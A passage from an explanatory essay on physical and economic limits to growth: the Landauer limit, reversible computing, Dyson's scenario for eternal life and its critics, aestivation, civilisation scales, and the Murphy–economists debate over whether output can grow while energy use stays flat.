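| A cell building a protein, per bit specified | 9.3 × 10^-20 | 32 |
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |

Including losses in generating and delivering electricity, switching a gate takes 1.5 × 10^-15 J of primary energy, about 520,000 times the Landauer limit. If humanity spent all its energy on switching gates, it could switch about 1.3 × 10^28 a second. With the Sun's whole output and gates that worked at the Landauer limit, it could switch 10^19 times as many. The greater power would account for a factor of about 2 × 10^13, and the greater efficiency for a factor of 520,000.

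Computing efficiency has improved much faster than energy use has grown. Since 1950 the energy needed to switch a logic device has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion, while world energy use has risen sixfold. Gurses cites an estimate that computations per joule have doubled every 2.6 years since 2000. At that pace, logic gates would reach the Landauer limit in about 50 years.

Conventional chips will probably stop improving before they reach the Landauer limit. A gate that switches fast and almost never fails needs an energy barrier of about a hundred times that limit, and ordinary gates turn that energy into heat every time they switch. This leaves room for roughly a 2,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or about 30 years at the recent pace.

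### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase much. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, and the gate has lost information. A computer that never loses information in this way is reversible.

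Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a reversible computer can carry out any computation. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until its memory is as it was at the start. It only has to use energy to set up the input and write the answer, however many steps the computation takes.

Even a reversible computer must use some energy to correct errors. Heat and quantum tunnelling occasionally flip bits, and restoring a flipped bit erases the record of the error. The computer can move its errors into spare bits for a while, but it must eventually erase those too. Quantum computers use reversible logic but still need this erasure. Google's Willow processor, for example, resets 48 of its quantum bits every 1.1 microseconds to remove errors. If the apparatus draws 26 kW, as a similar system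 did, it uses 6 × 10^-4 J per bit reset, about 2 × 10^17 times the Landauer limit at 300 K.

Faster computation also uses more energy per operation. According to Bennett and colleagues, driving a computation forward causes a kind of friction, and the energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. If errors were negligible, a civilisation with fixed power could use more matter to build a hundred times as many gates, run them at a tenth of the speed, and perform ten times as many operations a second.

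Errors prevent it from slowing down indefinitely, because a slower operation leaves more time for things to go wrong. If the friction loss is a/t for an operation lasting t seconds, and correcting errors costs b joules per second, each operation costs

a/t + bt

The energy per operation is lowest when t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). A civilisation with power P could therefore perform at most P/(2√(ab)) operations a second. Better hardware can lower both a and b, and cutting the error rate a hundredfold would allow ten times as many operations. Fixed power still limits computing, but the limit also depends on the quality of the machines.

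### Dyson's plan for living on finite energy

In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could last forever on a finite store of energy in a universe that kept expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a creature is organised, not on what it is made of. If consciousness needed flesh and liquid water, life would end when the energy to keep warm ran out.

Dyson then proposed a "biological scaling hypothesis". Suppose someone copied a living creature exactly, except with all its internal energies reduced by some factor, and put the copy in surroundings colder by the same factor. In quantum mechanics, lower energies mean slower change, so the copy would have the same experiences at a slower pace. He said that nobody could test this at the time.

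Under Dyson's hypothesis, the pace of life is proportional to temperature. So is the energy used in each moment of experience, because each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy. A creature's power use is therefore proportional to the square of its temperature. Dyson assumed that a person uses 200 W at 300 K and that each moment of consciousness lasts about a second. A copy of that person at 3 K would use 0.02 W and each moment would last about 100 seconds, so each moment would take about 2 J instead of 200 J.

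If life could keep cooling down, the energy it uses per moment would keep falling, but below some temperature it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it away. Dyson showed that the power a given amount of matter can radiate falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature, while the heat that life produces falls only as the square. (The fourth-power law applies to radiators thick enough to be opaque.) For a society like ours, with as much matter as Earth's biosphere, he put the limit at about 10^-21 K. By his formula, the society would use only about 5 × 10^-35 W at that temperature, but even that would eventually exhaust a finite store of energy.

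Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, staying active only part of the time while its radiators ran continuously. As the universe aged, life would get colder and sleep for more of each cycle. Its temperature and the share of time it spent awake would both fall as t^-α, where t is the age of the universe. Averaged over waking and sleeping, the pace of experience would then fall as t^(-2α) and power use as t^(-3α).

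The total of t^-n over all future time is infinite if n is 1 or less and finite if n is more than 1. Any α between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore gives unlimited experience from a finite amount of energy. Dyson took α = 3/8. Power then falls as t^(-9/8), and total experience grows as the fourth root of time, so experience doubles each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold.

Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity would use a total of 6 × 10^30 J from now to eternity. He compared this to eight hours of the Sun's total output, but at the Sun's actual luminosity it is about four and a half hours' worth. It is about eight times what the society would use if it kept using energy at its starting rate for as long as the universe has existed.

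Dyson wanted immortal beings to have growing memories, since he saw little point in living forever if they had to forget their origins to make room. A digital memory built from a finite number of atoms has a finite capacity. An analog memory stores information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. Dyson thought beings could measure such an angle ever more precisely as the stars moved apart, so the memory's capacity would grow, but only with the logarithm of time.

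### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that Dyson's strategy could not work in any universe that expands forever. They accepted his scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument but disputed his argument for hibernation.

Hibernating life needs an alarm clock to wake it. The clock uses energy, and it has a minimum working temperature for the same reason that life does. Even a perfectly efficient clock made of a finite amount of matter would eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it.

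Cooling also becomes harder than Dyson assumed. Colder bodies radiate at longer wavelengths. Eventually the wavelength would be much larger than the creature, which could then hardly radiate at all. The creature could grow as the universe expanded, but that would cause other problems.

Krauss and Starkman thought their most general argument was that a finite system has a finite number of states, so it cannot keep losing heat forever. Each time it loses heat, it drops to a state of lower energy, and eventually it would have no lower state left and could not go on computing. Reversible computing would not remove this limit, because a creature with limited memory has to erase something before it can learn anything new. It could rearrange the same data forever, but Krauss and Starkman did not think this would count as life.

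Dyson replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) that Krauss and Starkman were right if life is digital, but that he was right if it is analog. A system of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Once its thermal energy falls far below that gap, the system freezes and can no longer process information. Dyson's counterexample was a cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces, like the intelligent cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. The cloud would expand as it cooled, and the number of states open to each grain would rise with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so the cloud would never freeze.

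This answers the argument about a fixed number of states, but it doesn't address the problem of broken alarm clocks. It shows only that an expanding cloud would have states to compute with. Nobody has shown how the cloud could repair itself or hold a stable thought while its parts kept drifting apart. Dyson described the cloud as fiction that illustrated an abstract argument.

### What accelerating expansion changes

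In the late 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. This is a problem for Dyson's plan because an accelerating universe has a lowest temperature. Its horizon, the distance beyond which no signal can reach us, gives off a faint glow at about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. Life could not stay colder than this without refrigeration, which would use more energy than it saved. The acceleration also limits the region anyone can reach, but this would not hurt the plan, which needed only a finite supply of energy.

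Each moment of experience then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy can support only a finite number of moments. By Dyson's formula, a society like ours would need 4 × 10^-20 J per moment at that temperature. His 6 × 10^30 J would last for about 10^50 moments, compared with the 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang.

Living at the lowest temperature would be a poor choice if time were also limited, because each moment would take about 4 × 10^24 years. If matter decayed after 10^34 years, about the shortest proton lifetime that experiments allow, there would be time for fewer than three billion moments, about as many as there are seconds in 90 years. At a steady 6 × 10^-10 K, the same energy would last until the matter decayed and provide 7 × 10^29 moments.

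According to Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted by 2004 that his scenario fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. His analog cloud does not avoid the problem, because it too must keep getting colder.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, so a civilisation might save its energy until the universe has cooled. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this as a reason we see no aliens. They called it aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

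The background radiation, now at 2.7 K, will fall to the horizon's temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. Converting the Earth's mass into energy would then power more computing than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

They expected the practical gain to be smaller. A computer's own waste heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings, so it must run slowly to benefit from colder surroundings. If its temperature depends only on its own heat, cutting its power by a factor of 10,000 lets it do ten times as much computing with the same energy. Below about 10^-8 K, tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. A civilisation that had gathered the matter of a supercluster of galaxies could then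 run on 10 GW, about as much as a large power station, and erase 10^93 bits. At today's background temperature, the same energy would erase about 7 × 10^84.

Bennett and colleagues replied that erasing bits uses up negentropy rather than energy as such. Negentropy is their term for the difference between a system's present entropy and the most it could hold. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, at any time and whatever the temperature of the sky.

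Suppose a computer has a kilogram of water at 87 °C and another at 7 °C. An ideal engine running between them can supply the energy to erase bits, and the computer can put the entropy from erasing them into the cooler water. It can continue until both are at 47 °C, after erasing about 7 × 10^24 bits. The computer releases no heat into space, so a colder sky would not help.

The universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues therefore argue that a civilisation has no reason to wait while any matter it can reach is still outside its control or at a different temperature from the rest. Even after that, it could trap some of the background radiation in a box and, without waiting, run an engine on the temperature difference between the box and its own matter. The same reasoning applies to any activity that uses negentropy,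 including moving matter.

The reply removes the reason for staying idle now, but a colder universe would still be useful. After using up all such differences, a civilisation would still gain by waiting before it released its remaining heat into the sky. It would have to store that heat in the meantime, which a Dyson swarm does not do. A civilisation living on starlight loses nothing by using it now, since uncollected light escapes anyway. Waiting makes sense mainly for energy that the civilisation can store, such as the mass of the stars.

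Bennett and colleagues checked with Sandberg that they had summarised the original argument fairly. They also warned that both sides' simple models leave out parts of real cosmology, such as the limited amount of background radiation within reach.

### Ranking civilisations by something other than power

A civilisation's power use is a poor guide to what it can do if efficiency can vary by many powers of ten. Sagan proposed also ranking civilisations by stored information, with A for 10^6 bits (about the content of a book), B for 10^7, and so on. In 1973 he thought humanity might store 10^14 or 10^15 bits. According to Gray's article for Centauri Dreams, later estimates range from 10^18 to 10^25 bits, depending on whether they count only text or also video and computer storage.

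Sagan's letters add a measure of accumulated knowledge, which can grow while power stays the same. But they do not distinguish a library from a million copies of one film, and the result can change by a factor of ten million depending on the counting method. They also do not measure how fast a civilisation can use what it has stored.

John Barrow, an English cosmologist, ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. A Type I-minus civilisation manipulates objects of its own size, by building and mining. Type II-minus manipulates genes, III-minus molecules, IV-minus atoms, V-minus atomic nuclei and VI-minus elementary particles. The last type, Ω-minus, manipulates space and time. Barrow thought humanity had only just entered Type IV-minus. He said the reason for going smaller is that working on large things takes enormous amounts of energy.

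Barrow's scale captures skill that needs very little power, but it does not measure how much a civilisation can do at each size. A laboratory that moves one atom counts for as much as an industry that places trillions of them. The ranking also depends on what counts as manipulation. Gurses places humanity at VI-minus because physicists can set the spin of a single electron, but does not count nuclear reactors towards V-minus because reactors do not control each nucleus.

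Making devices smaller does not lower the minimum energy needed to reset a random bit either. That minimum is kT ln 2 whether the bit is stored in a lever or an electron's spin. Gurses estimates that shrinking transistors cut the energy per switch by a factor of at most about 250,000. The rest of the 500-billion-fold fall since 1950 came mainly from replacing vacuum tubes with transistors.

To combine the two scales, Gurses counts how many bits a civilisation could set each second if it spent all its power on doing so. The index is K + B, where K is the usual Kardashev value and B measures efficiency:

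B = (1/10) × log10(E0/E)

Here E is the energy used per operation and E0 is the Landauer limit at 2.7 K, or 2.6 × 10^-23 J. B is zero for a civilisation at that limit and negative for one that uses more energy per operation. Humanity's K is 0.73 and its B with modern gates is −0.78, which gives a total of −0.05.

| Civilisation | K | B | K + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity with present gates | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
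| Present power, gates at the Landauer limit at 300 K | 0.73 | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| 10^16 W with present gates | 1.00 | −0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 W, gates at the Landauer limit at 300 K | 2.00 | −0.20 | 1.80 |

Humanity would therefore gain more computing from perfecting its logic gates than from raising its power use 500-fold to 10^16 W. Once the gates reached the limit, further gains would require more power, colder surroundings or another place to put entropy.

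The index does not cover reversible logic, which can run below the Landauer limit, so a civilisation that computes mostly without erasing would rank too low. It also measures how much a civilisation could compute, not how much it does. Data centres use less than one percent of humanity's energy, and most of the rest heats, moves and transforms things, which Gurses does not count as operations. The index also counts every bit equally, whether it is set in a weather forecast or an unread email.

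## Can an economy keep growing once energy use stops growing?

An economy could in principle keep growing for centuries after its energy use levelled off, if people kept finding ways to get more value from the same energy. Nobody knows whether they could, because no large economy has had to do it for long. Even with unlimited energy, growth at today's rates probably could not last ten thousand years.

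Whether a society must approach the Dyson limit to keep getting richer depends on whether economic output can grow without more energy. If it can, a society could get richer while still using 20 TW, and there would be less reason to expect anyone to surround a star.

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of output. When output grows faster than energy use, intensity falls, and economists call this relative decoupling. Under absolute decoupling, output grows while energy use stays flat or falls. Once an economy's energy use reached a cap, it could keep growing only as long as absolute decoupling continued.

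### Murphy's argument

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made the best-known case that an economy cannot keep growing once energy use stops growing in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a 2012 post on his blog Do the Math. It reconstructs a dinner conversation with an unnamed economics professor, and Murphy admits that it favours his side because he remembered his own words better. The economist soon agrees that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing for many more centuries because of waste heat, but expects economic output to grow anyway.

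Murphy replies that if energy use is flat and output keeps growing, energy's share of spending must shrink towards zero. He thinks this is absurd, because energy is scarce and every activity needs it. If energy became cheap enough, one person could buy all of it, and everyone else would then offer more to get some back. Energy's share must therefore have a minimum, which the economist puts at one percent. Once the share reaches that minimum, Murphy says, the other 99 percent of the economy can't grow either. Any attempt to expand it would raise energy prices in step, causing inflation without real growth.

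Suppose energy takes 8 percent of output today, and both energy use and total spending on it stay fixed. After 300 years of continuous two percent growth, output is e^6, or about 403, times larger. Energy's share is then 8/403 percent, or about 0.02 percent, so anyone with one five-thousandth of the world's income could buy the whole supply.

Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (*Nature Physics*, 2022) extended the argument to food and materials. If physical goods are half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and output grows 2.3 percent a year, their share falls to 5 percent after a century and 0.5 percent after two. Murphy thought it more realistic that non-physical activities would never exceed some share of the economy. If that share were 75 percent, his illustrative figure, output would only double after physical growth ended.

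### What the economists replied

Abbot and Malani accuse Murphy of a category error, because he applies physical arguments to gross domestic product (GDP), which is not a physical quantity. GDP is the sum of the quantity of each good and service sold multiplied by its price. Abbot and Malani imagine a country that uses land to produce housing and entertainment. It can build taller houses, or televise a play so that far more people can watch it. It can also move land from housing to entertainment if people value that more. Each of these raises GDP without using more land. Similarly, a new pill that prevents dementia would add enormous value while using very little energy.

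At the dinner, the economist argued that chefs keep finding better ways to prepare and present the same dessert ingredients, and that people pay more for the result. Murphy answered that "it all goes in the same place", but later accepted that a society with constant energy use and constant GDP could keep improving its quality of life, perhaps for thousands of years. He calls this development rather than growth, and doubts it could continue at two percent a year. Noah Smith, an economist who trained in physics, replied on his blog Noahpinion that Murphy had conceded the whole argument, since economists count such improvements as growth.

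Smith also rejected the idea that someone could buy up all the energy. Nobody corners the market in air, which is vital, finite and free, because the price would rise as they bought it and they would probably lose money reselling it. But air is free because there is far more of it than anyone breathes, whereas a capped energy supply that people used in full would have a price. Food is a closer comparison. American households spent more than 40 percent of their budgets on it in 1901 and spend about an eighth now, and nobody has cornered it. But food became cheap while farms were producing more of it, so its history doesn't show what happens to a vital good in fixed supply.

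Prices reflect the value of the last unit people buy, so an essential good can have a low price. Losing one percent of the world's energy might do little economic damage, even though losing all of it would be fatal. Energy's small share of spending is evidence only about the effect of small losses.

Murphy also argued that some people would refuse to live in virtual worlds, however little energy those used, so total energy needs could not shrink towards zero. He doubted that the worlds would use so little energy anyway, since his university's supercomputer used as much power as 50,000 human bodies. Smith replied that growth does not have to reach everyone, so the economy could still grow even if a hundred people refused and their lives never improved. The economist Robin Hanson made the same point in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that if some fixed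 fraction of people could become better off exponentially, the average would rise exponentially too.

The claim that the other 99 percent would be stuck is also wrong as it stands. Suppose energy always takes one percent of spending and its quantity is flat, while the quantity of everything else grows two percent a year. Real growth is then the spending-weighted average of the two, or 1.98 percent a year. Energy becomes more expensive relative to other goods, but that is not the same as inflation. Murphy's conclusion follows only if people cannot produce more of everything else without more energy, which is what he set out to prove.

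### How easily other things can replace energy

A production function, a formula that gives output from inputs, makes the disagreement precise. Let E be energy and N everything else, including labour, machines and knowledge. A common choice is

Y = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution, meaning that if the price of energy rises by 1% relative to other inputs, firms cut their energy use relative to other inputs by σ%. If Y, E and N all equal 1 today, a is energy's current share of spending, which is 0.08 in the example. We now hold E at 1 and let N grow forever.

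If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the term with N shrinks towards zero as N grows. Output then approaches a ceiling:

Ymax = (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, output can't exceed 12.5 times today's level, however many machines and ideas people add. As output approaches that limit, energy's share of spending rises towards 100 percent, because energy is the only thing limiting growth.

If σ is exactly one, the formula becomes Y = E^a × N^(1−a), known as the Cobb–Douglas function. Output has no ceiling, and energy's share stays at 8 percent. If N grows 403-fold, output grows 250-fold, and a unit of energy costs 403 times as much relative to other goods. If σ is above one, output again has no ceiling, but energy's share falls towards zero.

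| Elasticity σ | Highest output with flat energy use | Longest that 2% growth could last | Energy's share when output is 403 times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 times today's | 32 years | out of reach |
| 0.5 | 12.5 times | 126 years | out of reach |
| 0.8 | 24,000 times | 505 years | 36% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 billion times | 1,140 years | 16% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 8% |
| 2 | no limit | no limit | 0.4% |
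| Infinite | no limit | no limit | 0.02% |

Energy's share falls to 0.02 percent only if σ is infinite, meaning that other things replace energy perfectly and its price never rises relative to theirs. Growth does not require this, which Murphy may be right to call absurd. Hanson pointed out that under a Cobb–Douglas function energy can keep a fixed share of income while output grows without bound, so a floor on the share does not stop growth.

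Murphy's conclusion requires σ to be below one over the long run and a limit on how effectively people can use energy. The economists' conclusion requires at least one of these conditions to fail. If people learn to get B times as much use from each joule, B × E replaces E in the formula and the ceiling rises by a factor of B. With σ below one, output could therefore still grow for ever, but in the long run only as fast as B.

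Physicists object that a function with σ of one or more allows any output from a tiny amount of energy, given enough of everything else. Kümmel (2024) stresses in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* that nothing happens without energy conversion. Abbot and Malani acknowledge work showing that both the Cobb–Douglas function and the more general one break the laws of thermodynamics, but reply that versions with a thermodynamic constraint would be just as sensitive to their parameters. The objection seems decisive for physical tasks, since heating a litre of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules, but it doesn't settle how much people will pay for what they do with the hot water.

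Economists debated this in the 1970s, with Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly on one side and Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz on the other. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* sides with Georgescu-Roegen and Daly, arguing that growth is limited by the rate at which nature regenerates, which ultimately depends on sunlight. It gives the example of eighteenth-century Japan, which slowed its economy so that people would not fell trees faster than they grew. It also quotes Solow as writing that the world can "get along without natural resources". But in the 1974 lecture this comes from, Solow also treated the answer as depending on the elasticity, or how easily other inputs can replace resources. The quoted words describe the case where they do so very easily. He added that if output per unit of resources had a ceiling close to its present level,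 catastrophe would be unavoidable.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimated the elasticity for fossil fuel from American data and found it very low in the short run. An earlier version of the paper described it as "near Leontief", meaning that firms need energy and other inputs in almost fixed proportions. A factory cannot run its furnaces on half the gas just because the price has doubled. Taken alone, an elasticity of 0.1 would cap output at about a third above today's.

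They also found that American technology began to save energy much faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Expensive energy makes it profitable to invent ways of using less, so energy is much easier to replace over decades than from one year to the next. They concluded that consumption could grow in the long run even if energy prices rose forever. Their model of the world economy in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) behaves the same way, and the scarce resource's share of costs stays fairly stable, as it would with a long-run elasticity of about one.

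This evidence supports the economists' view for the next several decades. It is much weaker support for the next several centuries, because it comes from a period when energy supplies were mostly growing. Part of the response may also have been a switch from one energy source to another, which would not help if total energy were capped. The table also shows that a small error in the elasticity can change the long-run result. Elasticities of 0.9 and 1 would be hard to tell apart in fifty years of data, but output can grow for ever at 1 and not at 0.9.

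Abbot and Malani assume an elasticity of one and use data from 66 countries, or 79 after the Soviet Union broke up, to estimate energy's share of output at 2 percent. With a share that small, ending the historical growth in energy use would lower annual output growth by only 0.04 percentage points.

They then ask when waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable if output kept growing at its historical rate. The answer depends on β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With β = 2.5, the median of earlier estimates for different industries, the Earth becomes uninhabitable in under 100 years. With β = 1.1 this takes under 200 years, and with β = 0.9 it never happens.

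The results vary so much largely because the model fixes output growth, so energy use has to grow faster to make up for any slowdown in productivity. With an energy share of 2 percent, replacing a tenth of a point of lost productivity growth takes five percentage points of extra energy growth. In a real economy, output would probably grow more slowly instead. The model still shows that an economy can need far more energy if ideas run short, even when energy is easy to replace.

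### The record of decoupling

Total energy use is population times output per person, divided by output per unit of energy. The growth rates therefore add and subtract. Between 1965 and 2020, according to Abbot and Malani, population grew 1.54 percent a year and output per person 1.73 percent, while energy use grew 2.07 percent. Output per unit of energy must have grown by the remainder, 1.2 percent a year. Murphy's estimate of the fall in energy intensity is similar, at 1.1 percent. (A table in Abbot and Malani's paper gives 1.89 percent for nearly the same period, so the figure is less certain than it looks.)

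If that improvement continued while energy use and population stayed flat, incomes could grow 1.2 percent a year, about 69 percent of their historical rate of 1.73 percent. If population instead fell by 0.53 percent a year, incomes could keep growing at the historical rate.

The latest figures also show relative decoupling. The IEA estimates that energy use grew by 1.3 percent in 2025, while the world economy grew by about three percent, so energy intensity fell by a little under two percent. If intensity kept falling by 1.2 percent a year and output grew by three percent, energy use would grow by 1.8 percent a year and reach the Dyson limit in about 1,700 years. If output grew by two percent a year, reaching the limit would take about 3,800 years, and if it grew by 1.2 percent, energy use would stay constant.

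Some rich countries have decoupled growth from energy use, expanding their economies without using more energy. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, although its output has grown by more than half. Britain uses roughly a quarter less, while its output has grown by more than a third. Part of this decoupling is only apparent, because rich countries now import goods they used to make. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland which found that much of its decoupling came from moving industry abroad. The world as a whole cannot do this, and its energy use has fallen only in recessions such as those of 2009 and 2020.

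Murphy's strongest point about the future is that efficiency has limited room left to improve. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs, and could improve only threefold before reaching the theoretical maximum for white light. At 1.2 percent a year, a threefold improvement would take 92 years, and a tenfold one 192. Computing can improve much more than lighting, but its gains are also limited unless computers become reversible. Once efficiency stops improving, energy intensity could fall only if people spent a larger share of their money on things that need little energy.

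The switch to renewables will probably also reduce measured energy intensity, because the Energy Institute counts less primary energy for solar power than for the same electricity from coal. This fall could be quick even if nobody used electricity more efficiently, but it would stop once the switch was complete.

Efficiency gains do not reduce energy use one for one. A car that needs less fuel is cheaper to drive, so its owner drives further, and may spend the rest of the savings on a flight. This is the rebound effect, which the English economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865 when he argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Murphy cites other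 work which found that greater use offsets efficiency gains, and that absolute decoupling appears impossible. In a recent example, AI's total energy use has kept rising even though the energy needed for each task has fallen steeply.

Rebound is a good reason to doubt that efficiency will stop energy use from growing, but it is less relevant to an economy that has already reached an energy cap. If drivers cannot get more fuel, a more efficient car can only take them further on the same amount. All of the gain goes into output, which is what growth with flat energy use would require.

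### Limits to value

Some economists and other writers think growth must end even if it needs no more energy, because people can get only so much value from a given amount of matter. In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every 15 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 over 10,000 years. There are about 10^70 atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person 10^140 times richer.

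Hanson dismissed so many lives per atom as physically impossible. To show how strange the riches would be, he described a gamble offered to someone at subsistence level whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. This person can either take today's average income, which is twenty times higher, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and become 10^140 times richer only if every die comes up 1. They would choose the dice. Hanson could not believe that any experience would be worth that to a human being.

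The gamble assumes that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Economists often use the logarithm instead, which implies that people are more cautious. The same person would then want a chance of about 1 in 107, and the choice no longer looks absurd. Under the logarithmic assumption, enormous growth in income would bring only modest growth in welfare, so Hanson's test does not rule out that growth in income. The test is a stronger argument against the view that welfare itself can keep growing exponentially.

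Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, argued on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, so growth could continue for ever in virtual reality. In a second post he imagined a universe with one person and a perfect virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson answered that, for this to be true, people would have to be willing to give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine, and he doubted that anyone would.

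Hanson expects strongly diminishing returns to better designs of every kind. If people's enjoyment of virtual worlds grew by four percent a year, it would increase a billionfold in 529 years. Someone who already had a superb world should then be willing to risk halving their enjoyment for a one in two billion chance of the later design. Smith instead thinks growth will end because people will learn to change their own desires until they are satisfied, and so have no reason to want more.

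Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a simpler version of the atom argument in *This Can't Go On*. At two percent growth a year, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The Galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He thinks the economy will more likely stagnate, collapse, or grow explosively until it hits its limits. An economy that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in about 250 years.

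Karnofsky's figure is generous, since nobody could reach the whole Galaxy in 8,200 years. Settlers who left today at the speed of light could reach about 10^66 atoms in 7,700 years, and by then the economy would be equal to one of today's world economies for each of those atoms. The argument also holds if the limit is wrong by a large factor. If an atom could support a million world economies, two percent growth would last only another 700 years.

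Hanson and Karnofsky therefore need a much weaker premise than Murphy, who must assume that output per joule has a ceiling fairly near its present level. Their atom argument works with almost any ceiling on value per atom, but it cannot be used to rule out growth over the next few centuries.

An obvious objection to measuring future growth in world-size economies per atom is that value does not sit in atoms one by one. In the online discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one reader divided Jeff Bezos's fortune of $200 billion among his 78 organs, which comes to about $3 billion each. That figure is no guide to how rich he could become, because his wealth depends on what the whole person does. Karnofsky agreed that the per-atom comparison is an aid to intuition and not a proof. He wrote in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that it could fail if people valued some experience at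 10^85 dollars, since one person having it would make the economy that large.

To show how far this is from anything we know, Karnofsky imagined that the best second of your life was worth as much as the world's yearly output, and that every atom in the Galaxy was a person who had a whole year of such seconds. An economy growing 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he used ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better to match the economy's output.

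Another reader suggested counting information instead of atoms, since people can value a broadcast that uses up no matter. But the Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, and for the Earth the limit is about 10^75 bits. An economy that began with a single bit and grew two percent a year would reach it in 8,720 years. However, information has no fixed value, so a limit on bits does not necessarily limit what people would pay for them.

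In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) try to close this gap by arguing that brains, being physical, can distinguish only a finite number of levels of value, so the value that matters to anyone's decisions is finite. They also calculate growth under extravagant assumptions. If people turned the Galaxy's whole mass into human beings at once, and each produced a million dollars a year for 100,000 years, the total would amount to a return of only 0.08 percent a year on everything humanity could invest now. If each produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would be 0.3 percent. They conclude that long-run growth can be at most polynomial, because the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time.

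That conclusion depends on a ceiling for value per unit of mass. Such a ceiling is plausible for creatures like us but would be harder to defend for minds designed to care intensely about small differences. The conclusion also depends on output ten thousand years apart being comparable. Statisticians measure growth between neighbouring years, when people buy mostly the same things, and multiply the results together. They could in principle record two percent growth every year for 8,200 years, as each generation came to prefer slightly different things from the last. Measured output would then have grown by a factor of 3 × 10^70, but nobody from our time need agree that life had become that many times better.

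## Would civilisations grow to the limit, and have any done so?

Astronomers have not confirmed a Dyson sphere around any star or found a galaxy whose heat shows that a civilisation uses most of its starlight. Recent human history also gives little support to Dyson's premise that population pressure pushes a species towards using its star's full output. But the premise may not need to hold for every civilisation, because even if most stopped growing, the few that did not could fill a galaxy.

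### Does population pressure drive growth?

Malthus expected people to have more children whenever they could feed them. Over the past sixty years birth rates have mostly fallen instead, and they are lowest where people are richest. World population was growing by about two percent a year in the early 1970s and now grows by less than one percent. In 2024 the United Nations projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

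An earlier forecast shows how badly a long trend can mislead. In 1960, a few months after Dyson's paper and in the same journal, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues reported that the growth rate of world population had risen in proportion to the population itself since antiquity. If N is the population and g a constant, N grows by g × N² a year, which gives

N(t) = N0 / (1 − g × N0 × t)

This becomes infinite when t = 1/(g × N0). As Mullan and Haqq-Misra recount, von Hoerner used g = 5 × 10^-12 per year and the 1972 population of 3.7 billion, and got a time of 54 years, which put the date at 2026. There are now about 8.3 billion people. The curve had fitted many centuries of data, but it failed because people began to have smaller families.

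Energy use per person has also stopped rising in many rich countries. In the United States it peaked in the 1970s and is now about a fifth lower, although imports account for part of the fall. Worldwide, population growth accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in energy use between 1965 and 2020, and use per person rose by only about 0.5 percent a year. If population stopped growing and use per person kept rising at that rate, humanity would reach the Dyson limit in nearly 5,800 years, four times as long as it would take if both kept growing as before. If use per person also levelled off, at the current American level of about 9,000 watts, 10.3 billion people would use about 95 TW, a four-trillionth of the Sun's output.

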